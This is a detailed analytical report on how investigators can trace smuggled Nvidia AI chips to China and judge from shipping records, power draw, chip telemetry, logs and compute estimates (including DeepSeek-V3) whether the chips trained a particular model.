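In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Super Micro's. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) sets out the allegations. A local company called Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Buyers of such servers had to be on an approved list and document the end user and end use, and they could not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site.

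The site was a data center run by Chief Telecom. Prosecutors say the defendants knew it lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers, concealed this, and had the Nvidia manager report that the required verification was complete. At about 14 kilowatts each, the servers would have needed about 1.8 megawatts. National statistics would not reveal a shortfall of that size, as they could for the Thai orders, but an honest inspector would have found it in one visit to the building.

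The prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) lists the routes as 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. According to Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, the authorities seized the other 56, which the exporters had declared as bound for Japan. The location of those 56 is the best-established fact in the case because the authorities hold them, while the rest of the case awaits trial.

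Taiwan has no law that specifically criminalizes exporting advanced AI chips to China, as IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's Most Advanced AI Servers Reached China Despite US Export Controls* explained in July, so prosecutors have relied on charges such as forgery and breach of trust. This helps anyone studying shipment records because the court will have to decide whether the documents themselves were false, whereas in most smuggling cases false paperwork is only a means to the crime.

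IBTimes UK also reported an allegation that the equipment was kept for a while in a Taiwanese data center to make it seem that it had never left the island. If so, a visitor could have seen genuine servers there and written an accurate report that was out of date within weeks.

Reports at that stage described about 50 servers with GB300 chips, worth around $21 million. The indictment the following month specified B300s. The names are easy to confuse, but a GB300 rack contains 72 AI chips and a B300 server usually contains eight, so anyone who took the 50 servers for racks would have overestimated the computing power by a factor of nine. They could have caught the mistake from the price, which works out to about $420,000 per machine. That is plausible for eight chips, but for 72 it would be less than $6,000 per chip.

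### Goods under another name

False records can also hide chips that exist. In Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation based in Houston, Texas businessman Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. The chips left for Singapore and Malaysia under false descriptions and went on to Hong Kong and mainland China. The U.S. attorney gave "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers" as examples of those descriptions, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

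The descriptions were too ordinary to draw attention, and an honest exporter of AI servers might also write "computer servers". An analyst searching export data for "H100" would have found nothing. The buyer's history was much more revealing. Hao Global had been inactive since its founding in 2014 and had almost no assets, yet it suddenly received more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China. These bank records showed that the company named on the paperwork could not have been buying for itself, as power records would have shown in Thailand.

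In a related case, prosecutors charged a New York man, Tom Gong, with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the relabeling in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized more than $30 million in equipment the next day. Hsu pleaded guilty, but the charges against Gong were only allegations when prosecutors announced them.

Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling the chips, but his plea does not establish what anyone did with them. The U.S. attorney said such chips could help design weapons and operate drones. Prosecutors did not speculate about how the chips that got through were being used.

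### A serial number in a Shanghai loan filing

One of the most convincing records of a chip's location comes from bank loan filings. In November 2026, Bloomberg examined filings for a 96 million yuan loan from Shanghai Innovation Bank to a company called Shanghai Shuoyao. The borrower had offered a rack of equipment at a Shanghai data center as collateral, and the filings included the rack's serial number. The Straits Times published Bloomberg's report as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

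Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia chips into servers and racks. The model name matched Gigabyte's version of the GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. The rack is about two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Exporting one to China has always required a US license.

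The borrower wrote the filing and Gigabyte's warranty system supplied the model, and the two had no obvious reason to coordinate. A made-up number would probably have matched nothing, or the wrong product. The bank also had good reason to check that the collateral existed, because its money was at stake. Borrowers do sometimes exaggerate their collateral, and someone could have copied the number from a rack elsewhere, so a site visit would still be useful. But a false entry would have been risky for the borrower, and admitting to having restricted hardware brought it no obvious benefit beyond the loan.

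The filing is good evidence that one rack was in Shanghai, but it contains no evidence that the rack was training a model. Bloomberg could not establish how the rack reached China, and Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. The loan papers cover only the equipment pledged as collateral, a tiny part of a site planned for as many as 800,000 servers.

A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site and described another with GB200 chips, a slightly older Blackwell product. The H200 servers are harder to trace because their documents gave model names that pointed to Gigabyte but no serial numbers. Someone could use the names to check whether such a model exists, but not whether these particular machines do.

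Shanghai Kezhan also appears in the customs record that supplied the price used above. In May 2025 it received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia that was described as "storage chassis". But the product code was for computing servers, and the unit price was $264,108, which is far too high for a storage chassis but normal for a server with Hopper chips. At that price, the shipment would contain about 42 units. This doesn't prove what was in the crates, but it suggests that some parts of a customs document can be more reliable than others. A price is harder to falsify than a description because it has to be consistent with payments, insurance and duty.

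### What trade data can find

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data from Southeast Asia, Chinese government records and company registers to look for shipments of restricted Nvidia chips. It identified 50 export shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026).

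The method depends on customs declarations that name the product. A record that lists a restricted Nvidia chip bound for Hong Kong or China is itself a lead. Company registers then help show who is behind the exporter and the recipient.

Procurement records name the institution that wanted the chips, whereas a customs record may name only a trading company. In these records, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. But a contract doesn't prove that the chips arrived, and the 56 chips are not known to have come from the 50 shipments.

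C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. That method would miss Hsu's "adapter cards", Gong's SANDKYAN goods and Shanghai Kezhan's "storage chassis", as well as shipments through countries that don't release detailed customs data.

The 50 shipments average $268,000 each, about the price of one server, and their combined value is about 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment. The sample is probably also unrepresentative. Smugglers who write the real product name on a customs form are either careless or don't expect anyone to look, and neither is likely to be true of large, well-organized networks. C4ADS's data are therefore good evidence that restricted chips travel these routes, but a poor basis for estimating how many do.

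### What makes a record reliable

Unlike the others, the records that held up in these cases were written by an independent party with a reason to be accurate, listed serial numbers, and agreed with physical limits.

Independent records of where chips are located are hard to find, even outside the shipping papers. Super Micro's auditors worked for Super Micro, the seller, and prosecutors say the buyer's executives helped manage the auditors' access. An electricity company's records are more independent because the company reads the meter itself.

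Serial numbers make a false record much easier to disprove, though they don't guarantee that a record is true. An investigator can compare a number with the manufacturer's data and check whether it appears in two places. The number has to come from the machine itself rather than a label, because labels can be moved. The December inspection in Thailand could therefore have produced a list of genuine serial numbers taken from labels on worthless equipment.

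Depending on their situation, the person who writes a document may have reason to be accurate about only part of it. The buyers in Thailand and Taiwan could get servers only by naming an acceptable end user and site, so their statements about both deserved the least trust. They had good reason to state the quantity correctly, because they were paying for it.

Checking a record against physical limits can disprove it but can't confirm it. A company with 100 megawatts of spare capacity could be running its servers, or it could have sold them and left the building empty. Still, this check is often the best place to start, because it takes little effort and doesn't require the buyer's cooperation.

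These properties should change the probabilities an analyst assigns to the first two steps. For an established cloud company with a working data center, enough power and a register of serial numbers, 95% and 90% may be too low. For a new company with no known site, buying restricted chips in a country that smugglers use for transit, the chance that the chips stayed could easily be below 50%. If that chance were 40% instead of 90% and the other figures stayed the same, the probability that the full accusation is true would fall from 18% to about 8%.

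A record of where a chip was on one day covers only that day, and the alleged training may have taken weeks or months. Showing that the chips stayed in place requires at least two reliable sightings of the same serial numbers, one before the alleged training and one after it, and some reason to think that nobody moved the chips in between.

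## Whether installed chips were training or doing other work

Installed chips can sit idle for months or run around the clock on work other than training. Finding the same serial numbers in the same racks before and after an alleged training run shows only that the chips were available for it. An investigator still has to establish that they were running and that they were training a model.

### Delivered chips that are not running

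New servers need power, cooling, network cabling and testing before they go into use. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to start earning money after delivery. By late 2025 the company had cut this to weeks.

Delays like this have a large effect on the number of chips running worldwide. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips start work one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. About 20% to 40% of the computing power sold was therefore not yet in use.

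The share is this high because the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so much of it was bought recently. The share is also uncertain because Epoch AI assumed the length of the delay and did not count idle machines. Nvidia may book a sale when a server maker takes the chips, some time before a cloud company receives the finished server, so a delivery receipt from the data center is a better starting point than a sales figure.

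For a single shipment, the installation delay matters mainly when the delivery and the model's release are close together. If a company received its chips on March 1 and released a model on May 1, installation would have left little time for a long training run, and the company probably trained the model on other chips. If it released the model a year after delivery, a few weeks of installation would make little difference.

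Installed chips also lose working time to failures and repairs, and operators hold some back as spares. In a large training job, every step waits for the slowest chip, so one fault can delay thousands of healthy machines. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites research in which overheating chips, overloaded processors and congested network links cut training speed by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. Faults like these reduce how much training a cluster can do, but they rarely explain why a whole consignment did none, though a missing power connection could.

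### Who uses the running chips

Leading AI labs use a large minority of the world's running AI chips, perhaps half. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world total if 16 million H100-equivalents were running and 51% if 12 million were. The figures for individual labs are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

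Part of the rest goes to smaller model developers and to companies that run openly available models or build systems for images, biology and robotics. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's own models for companies. Recommendation engines are another large use. Outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that Meta split its chips about equally between recommendation engines and its most advanced AI, although Epoch AI thinks the balance may since have shifted toward advanced AI. Scientists also use AI chips to run simulations.

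Running a recommendation system also involves training. The recommenders behind Instagram's feed are large transformers, the same type of network as a language model, and Meta has to train them before they can select videos for users. A company could truthfully declare that a site is for recommendation engines and still train models there every day.

### How AI companies divide their computing

Judging by the available figures, the companies that build the leading models spend at least as much on research and training as on serving users.

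| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Reported spending |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Press reports of company projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion (66%) | At most $3.0 billion (34%) | Stock market filing |

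Epoch AI derived the 2024 figures from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. Assuming three years would raise the combined share of research and training only from 74% to 77%. More seriously, the figures leave out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, so they understate how much computing went to serving those models.

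For Anthropic's 2025 figures, Epoch AI took the training cost from press reports and calculated the inference cost from a reported 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. The 2026 figures are better because they come from the company's filing for its public offering, analyzed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). But the larger category includes Anthropic's internal use of its Claude models, which is inference. The company also describes its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost, so no particular group of chips corresponds to the 66%.

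Financial accounts can overstate the share of computing used for research and training, because research budgets also cover salaries. TechSpot reported that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, against a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. If both figures were entirely computing, research and training would make up 72% of computing spending. Epoch AI's estimate of an even split is more believable.

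### Final training runs are a small share

Most research computing goes to experiments and data generation rather than to the final training run that produces a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training costs in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had recently gone public, for periods covering parts of 2024 and 2025.

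They took the total research cost from press reports or company filings and estimated the cost of most of the final runs with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization and price are both uncertain. On H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.2 million at 35% utilization and $1.50 per chip-hour, but $5.6 million at 15% and $3. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI started instead from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At the same hourly prices, the cost is $130 million if every value is low and $1.2 billion if every value is high.

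MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's family, the estimate drops to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, so the three companies differ less than they appear to. All these figures are shares of spending. Chips sit idle between jobs more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation.

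A lab that moves its chips between jobs will use almost all of them for some training, even if only for an afternoon's experiment. The probability that a consignment of its chips ever trained anything is therefore much higher than the share of computing used for final runs, which was about 7% of what OpenAI paid for in 2024. For such a lab, the probability that the chips ran training should be higher than the 60% in the chain calculation, perhaps 95%, and the probability that they ran the alleged training should be lower than 50%. If this second probability were 20%, the whole accusation would be about 12% likely to be true, down from 18%. For a cloud company that rents out its chips, even the 60% would need some evidence about the customers.

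### Inference inside training

Reinforcement learning makes the division between training and inference hard to apply, because generating a model's attempts at a task can take far more computing than updating its parameters. Denain and Wu assumed a utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, against 15% to 35% for more traditional training, because generating text uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Developers also use finished models to write synthetic data for training the next model.

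Suppose that in a training run, 1,000 chips generate attempts while 100 others update the parameters. A perfect detector on every chip would find training on 100 and inference on the rest. Each reading would be correct, but counting only the chips classified as training would miss most of the computing that went into the run. A rule or accusation about training therefore has to specify whether "training" covers only the chips that change parameters or every chip that contributes to the run.

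Chips sold for inference can also be used in training a model. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US export rules, is slow for conventional training but about 20% faster than an H100 at inference, according to the Washington think tank IFP. That speed also makes it useful for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic data. A buyer could therefore say honestly that its H20s are "for inference" while using them to help train a new model.

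In 2025, IFP used the size of H20 orders as circumstantial evidence that Chinese companies planned large clusters. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of the chips for $16 billion. To stay under the US limit on supercomputers in China, they would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centers with fewer than 2,700 each, which would be very inefficient. This is a good argument for larger clusters but weak evidence of training, because companies with hundreds of millions of users also want large clusters for inference.

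IFP's evidence of training came from Tencent's own reports, which suggest that Tencent may have used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model. IFP calculated that this would have taken at least four months on a cluster below the limit. Four months is a plausible length for a training run, so the calculation doesn't show that the cluster was over the limit. Tencent's reports are still better evidence of training than the size of the order, because they describe how the company used its chips.

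### Training in a chip's power draw

Electrical measurements offer more direct evidence. Each training cycle has a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that calculates how each parameter should change, and an optimizer update that applies the changes. Inference uses only forward passes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, causing a short, deep dip in the chip's power draw.

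In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, in training and inference, and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. The optimizer update appeared to be the clearest sign of training.

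The test conditions were favorable because the researchers used a single chip, ran each job alone in a loop, and made sure every training recording contained a complete update. They also tested several ways of disguising training. The most effective one lowered detection to about half for some models, until the researchers added a rule specifically for detecting the update. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

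User requests often arrive in bursts, so chips doing inference can swing between idle and nearly full power, as *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) describes. In *Minos* (2026), inference on a Llama model produced power spikes throughout, while a physics program on the same type of AMD chip left the chip near idle most of the time, with occasional tall spikes. Average power is therefore a poor guide to the type of work, and an investigator needs a record of how power changed from moment to moment.

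A different approach is to build a detector that learns what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small language model. The detector learned only from inference and idling, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

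The detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for many chips raising the alarm together. The method also depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the alarm was on for almost all of the idle time. An inspector would notice that, but a recording that secretly included training could make the detector miss training with no visible sign of failure. Running a known training job as a test can expose some of these failures, but not all of them.

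### A meter for the whole building

One meter on a building's power supply would be much easier for inspectors to install than a probe on every chip. Such a meter could pick up the rhythm of a large training job. The chips compute together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Inference has no shared rhythm because requests start and finish at different times.

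Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw of a data center and looked for this cycle. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the best disguise they tried, the method missed most five-minute samples but still detected at least 87% of the runs over a full day of monitoring. In small experiments, this disguise also made training use two to four times as much computing.

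The method was tested only on simulated power data, so no one has yet shown that it works as well in a real data center. Other machinery or software with a similar cycle can also cause false positives. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A monthly electricity bill is far too coarse, so the power disclosures Malaysia plans to require could help show that a site was running but not that it was training models.

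Power readings are also much better at identifying the type of work than at measuring its amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on the amount of hidden computation.

### The chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, which software can read once a second with almost no overhead. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop processor to the data center B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It also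 worked well on chip models that were not in its training data.

The classifier correctly identified 98.9% of training samples and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others as training. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 32, compared with 3 for the delivery record in the earlier example. With the same 20% prior, a positive result would raise the probability of training to 89%, compared with 43% for the delivery record.

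The share of positive results that are correct also depends on how much of the work is training. More than half of the runs in the experiment were training, so nearly all the positive results were correct. In a data center where only 5% of the samples were training, the same error rates would make about 37% of the positive results false.

An uncooperative operator could disguise training to make it harder to recognize. When the classifier had not seen the most difficult disguise before, it detected less than half of the training hidden that way. It detected at least 99.6% of jobs spread over several chips, which is encouraging because large models need many chips. The operator could also report false values, since its own software reads the counters. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that monitoring would need protected hardware to read the counters, sign the results and check the monitoring software.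 Without that hardware, the results are good evidence only if the operator has no reason to lie.

### Traffic between chips

Chips exchange far more data when training a large model than when using it to answer questions. In the simplest training arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and works on different data, and the chips combine their proposed changes to the model after every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 140 gigabytes. A 1,000-word answer is only a few kilobytes. Large models split over several chips also generate heavy traffic when answering questions, so the difference is clearest in the links between separate groups of chips.

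*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference to prevent training as well as detect it. In its example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside, which is enough for users' text but too slow for training updates. This limit is less effective against reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate attempts at tasks mainly send out text.

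Inspectors could also record the data entering and leaving the accelerators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines a system in which tamper-evident taps save random samples of this traffic for inspectors to check later against the declared work. Taps close to the chip would reveal the most but would be very hard to install, and encryption could make their recordings unreadable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes a secure device on the connection between a data center's clusters and the outside world. Both are designs, without accuracy figures like those from the power and counter experiments.

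### Job logs and training transcripts

Large clusters use a program called a scheduler to assign jobs to chips. Its log normally shows who started each job, when it ran and how many chips it used. A job that held 4,000 chips for two months was probably training, since inference services tend to grow and shrink with demand. But the person who submits a job writes its name and description, and the operator can edit the log. Like the shipping papers, the log is much better evidence when it matches records that someone else keeps, such as a tenant's bills.

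Inspectors can also use logs to account for the chips' total compute. The 1,000 H100s in the Malaysian example provide 720,000 GPU-hours in 30 days. If inspectors could confirm what the chips did for 700,000 of those hours, the remaining 20,000 would allow about 3 × 10²² FLOP at 40% utilization. That would rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP on those chips that month, even if the inspectors never learned how the remaining hours were used.

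Inspectors could confirm that a declared training run took place by repeating part of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* links this idea to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the code, the data in the order the model saw them, and copies of the parameters saved at regular intervals. An inspector loads one saved copy, repeats the computation up to the next, and compares the result with that copy. The comparison has to allow for small differences because chips don't always add numbers in the same order.

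Rerunning a small random sample of a transcript's segments can be enough to detect falsification. If 5% of 1,000 segments are false, rerunning 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment and takes about 6% of the original computing. The chance is much lower if the developer falsified only a few segments.

A transcript that passes is very strong evidence that the developer carried out the declared training. It doesn't prove which chips did the work or that they did nothing else. The developer also has to hand over its code and data, so both sides would need a data center they trust not to leak them. The report on verification mechanisms calls this "a tall order". A developer that wants to hide a run can decline to keep a transcript, and for most past training runs an investigator will have only the logs that survive.

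### Circumstantial signs

If nobody measured what the chips were doing at the time, investigators must rely on other information about the company. The table ranks five common signs by how much each would raise the probability of training, starting from 43%, the probability after the delivery of 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example. The frequencies are guesses and apply to companies that already have the chips.

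| Sign | Companies that trained a large model | Companies that did not | Probability of training if present | If verified as absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published report on a model of its own | 60% | 3% | 94% | 24% |
| Staff with experience of large training runs | 90% | 15% | 82% | 8% |
| High-speed links between thousands of chips | 90% | 40% | 63% | 11% |
| Most of the chips in one cluster | 80% | 50% | 55% | 23% |
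| Large data storage | 95% | 80% | 47% | 16% |

A detailed model report is the best sign that a company has trained a model, because a company that hasn't would find one hard to write. The lack of a report is much weaker evidence that a company hasn't trained one, since many developers keep their models or methods private. A report may also describe training on rented chips in another country, so it is better evidence that the company trained a model than that it used the chips from a particular shipment.

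Few people know how to train the most advanced models. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that roughly tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to this work. A company that hires 50 of them probably intends to train a model, and a company with none would struggle to train one. Staffing will become a less useful sign of training as AI systems take over more of the research.

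*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that high-speed links are close to a requirement for training at the largest scale. But buyers also want them for running large models, and some servers include them as standard. The absence of these links is therefore stronger evidence against such training than their presence is evidence for it. Their absence would be weaker evidence if developers became good at spreading a training run over many sites with slower connections.

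Cluster size is also weak evidence of whether chips were used for training. Several sites of about 5,000 chips each could share one training run, and a single large site may run only inference. Small clusters could also be used for research. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to make about half of the technical advances behind two well-known models. Testing whether such ideas work at full scale takes far more chips.

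Storage is the weakest indicator of training because training text takes up little space. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) need about 60 terabytes, which a single storage server can hold. A video service that trains no models would need much more.

These signs tend to occur together, so an investigator can't treat each one as independent evidence. The people who know how to train large models also write the reports about them, and fast links usually come with large clusters. If a company has published a detailed report on its own model, learning that it employs experienced researchers adds almost nothing. A month of scheduler logs from the site would be much more informative, because they record the jobs run on the chips themselves.

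## Tying a stock of chips to a particular model and developer

Once an investigator has established that a company's chips were used for training, an accusation also has to name the right model and developer. The model's size is a good place to start, because the computation needed to train it limits which stocks of chips could have produced it in the time available.

### The hardware formula

The usual calculation multiplies four numbers:

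training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this method because developers need to know whether they have passed the thresholds in the EU's AI Act. For example, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The formula is C = N · L · H · U, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of processors, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed in FLOP per second and U is the average share of that peak the job achieved.

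Each term has its own typical error.

- **Number of chips.** The formula needs the chips that took part in the run, which may be far fewer than the company owns. If the number changed partway through, the Commission tells developers to calculate each period separately and add the results.
- **Time.** The dates on which a run began and ended overstate the time if the job stopped for repairs or restarts.
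- **Peak speed.** This comes from the chip's specifications, but it depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. For a mixture of chips, the Commission uses an average weighted by the number of each type.
- **Utilization.** Outsiders normally have to guess this. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for conventional training, while the Commission's worked examples use 50%.

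The errors multiply, so if all four estimates are 10% too high, the result is 46% too high. The European Commission accepts an overall error of up to 30% of the reported estimate and expects developers to document their assumptions.

In one of its examples, a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, according to the model card, a short description that the developer publishes with a model. Converting the hours to seconds and multiplying by the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second and by 50% utilization gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This method suits people who already have records of the run. Shipping papers supply only the peak speed and a maximum number of chips, and that maximum covers only the shipped chips because the company may have rented others.

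Two honest estimates of the computation used for the same model can also differ because they count different things. For the largest models, the Commission counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer privately generates 100 samples of training text and keeps the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100. The developer can leave out failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of a separate model whose outputs the new one learns from. An investigator comparing a developer's figure with a stock of chips should check what the figure includes, because the work left out may have used the same chips.

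### DeepSeek-V3's disclosed run

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and used it as the base for R1, the model that prompted the 2025 smuggling investigation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to check the hardware formula against a second method.

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Of these, 2.664 million went to the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 to extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 to the final adjustments. If all 2,048 chips ran throughout, the full training would have taken about 57 days.

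The second method ignores the hardware. For most large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so the smaller number is the right one to use:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

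At their 16-bit peak, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.788 million chip-hours. They therefore achieved about a third of that peak, which is believable for a well-run job.

This calculation is easy to get wrong. Using all 671 billion parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times what the cluster could have done at peak, so that mistake is easy to catch with the hardware formula. Other mistakes give more plausible answers. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, and an analyst who assumed 35% utilization of the 8-bit peak speed would get about twice the real figure. Assuming 50% of the 16-bit peak, as in the Commission's examples, gives 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The excess is about a third of that estimate, just outside the Commission's margin.

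The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but DeepSeek supplied the numbers for both. Anyone can check the parameter count because DeepSeek published the model, but outsiders have to trust DeepSeek's figures for tokens, chips and hours. Comparing the two methods mainly catches careless falsehoods, because a developer that wanted to hide part of a run could choose false figures that agree with each other.

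The report also states that its figures exclude earlier research and experiments. Its well-known training cost of $5.6 million is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

### A fleet of 50,000 chips

In January 2025, *DeepSeek Debates*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. The public part of the analysis doesn't include shipment records, but suppose the estimate is right and a perfect set of delivery receipts confirms it. The formula then gives an upper limit on how much computing those chips could have done in the same 57 days.

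| Term | V3's training run | Ceiling for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2,048 | 50,000 |
| Time | 57 days | 57 days |
| 16-bit peak speed per chip | 989 trillion FLOP per second | 989 trillion FLOP per second |
| Utilization | 33% | 100% |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The ceiling is about 74 times the compute used in the actual run. The number of chips accounts for a factor of 24, and assuming perfect utilization accounts for a factor of 3. A delivery receipt doesn't include an end date for the work, and assuming a full year of use would make the ceiling more than six times higher again.

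Even this ceiling is too high if the stock includes slower chips, so knowing the exact chip models can matter as much as knowing the number of chips. Patel and colleagues put the stock at about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with more H20s on order. The head of the American company Scale AI claimed on television that there were 50,000 H100s, but heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that this figure may have come from confusing these versions. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed. If the other 30,000 of those 50,000 chips were all H20s, the average peak speed would fall to about 484 trillion operations per second and the ceiling to 36 times the V3 run.

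DeepSeek can have had a large fleet and still used only a small part of it for the final training run, although many people in early 2025 took the fleet's size as a sign that the company had lied about the run. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure wrong as a measure of what the model cost to develop, because it leaves out research and hardware, but they did not show that the final run used more than 2,048 chips. They thought DeepSeek shared the fleet with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, and that the two used the chips at several sites for trading, inference, research and training. Using 4% of such a fleet for a two-month final run would be quite ordinary.

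The same numbers make it hard to show that a particular consignment was used for training. Suppose investigators prove that a crate of H800s reached DeepSeek before V3's training began, and that the company owned 10,000 H800s. Without other information, the chance that any one chip in the crate was part of the 2,048-chip cluster is only about 20%. If they know only that the chip was one of 50,000, the chance is about 4%. DeepSeek trained V3, and used H800s to do it if its report is honest, but investigators would still need evidence that links the crate to the cluster, such as serial numbers from the cluster's racks.

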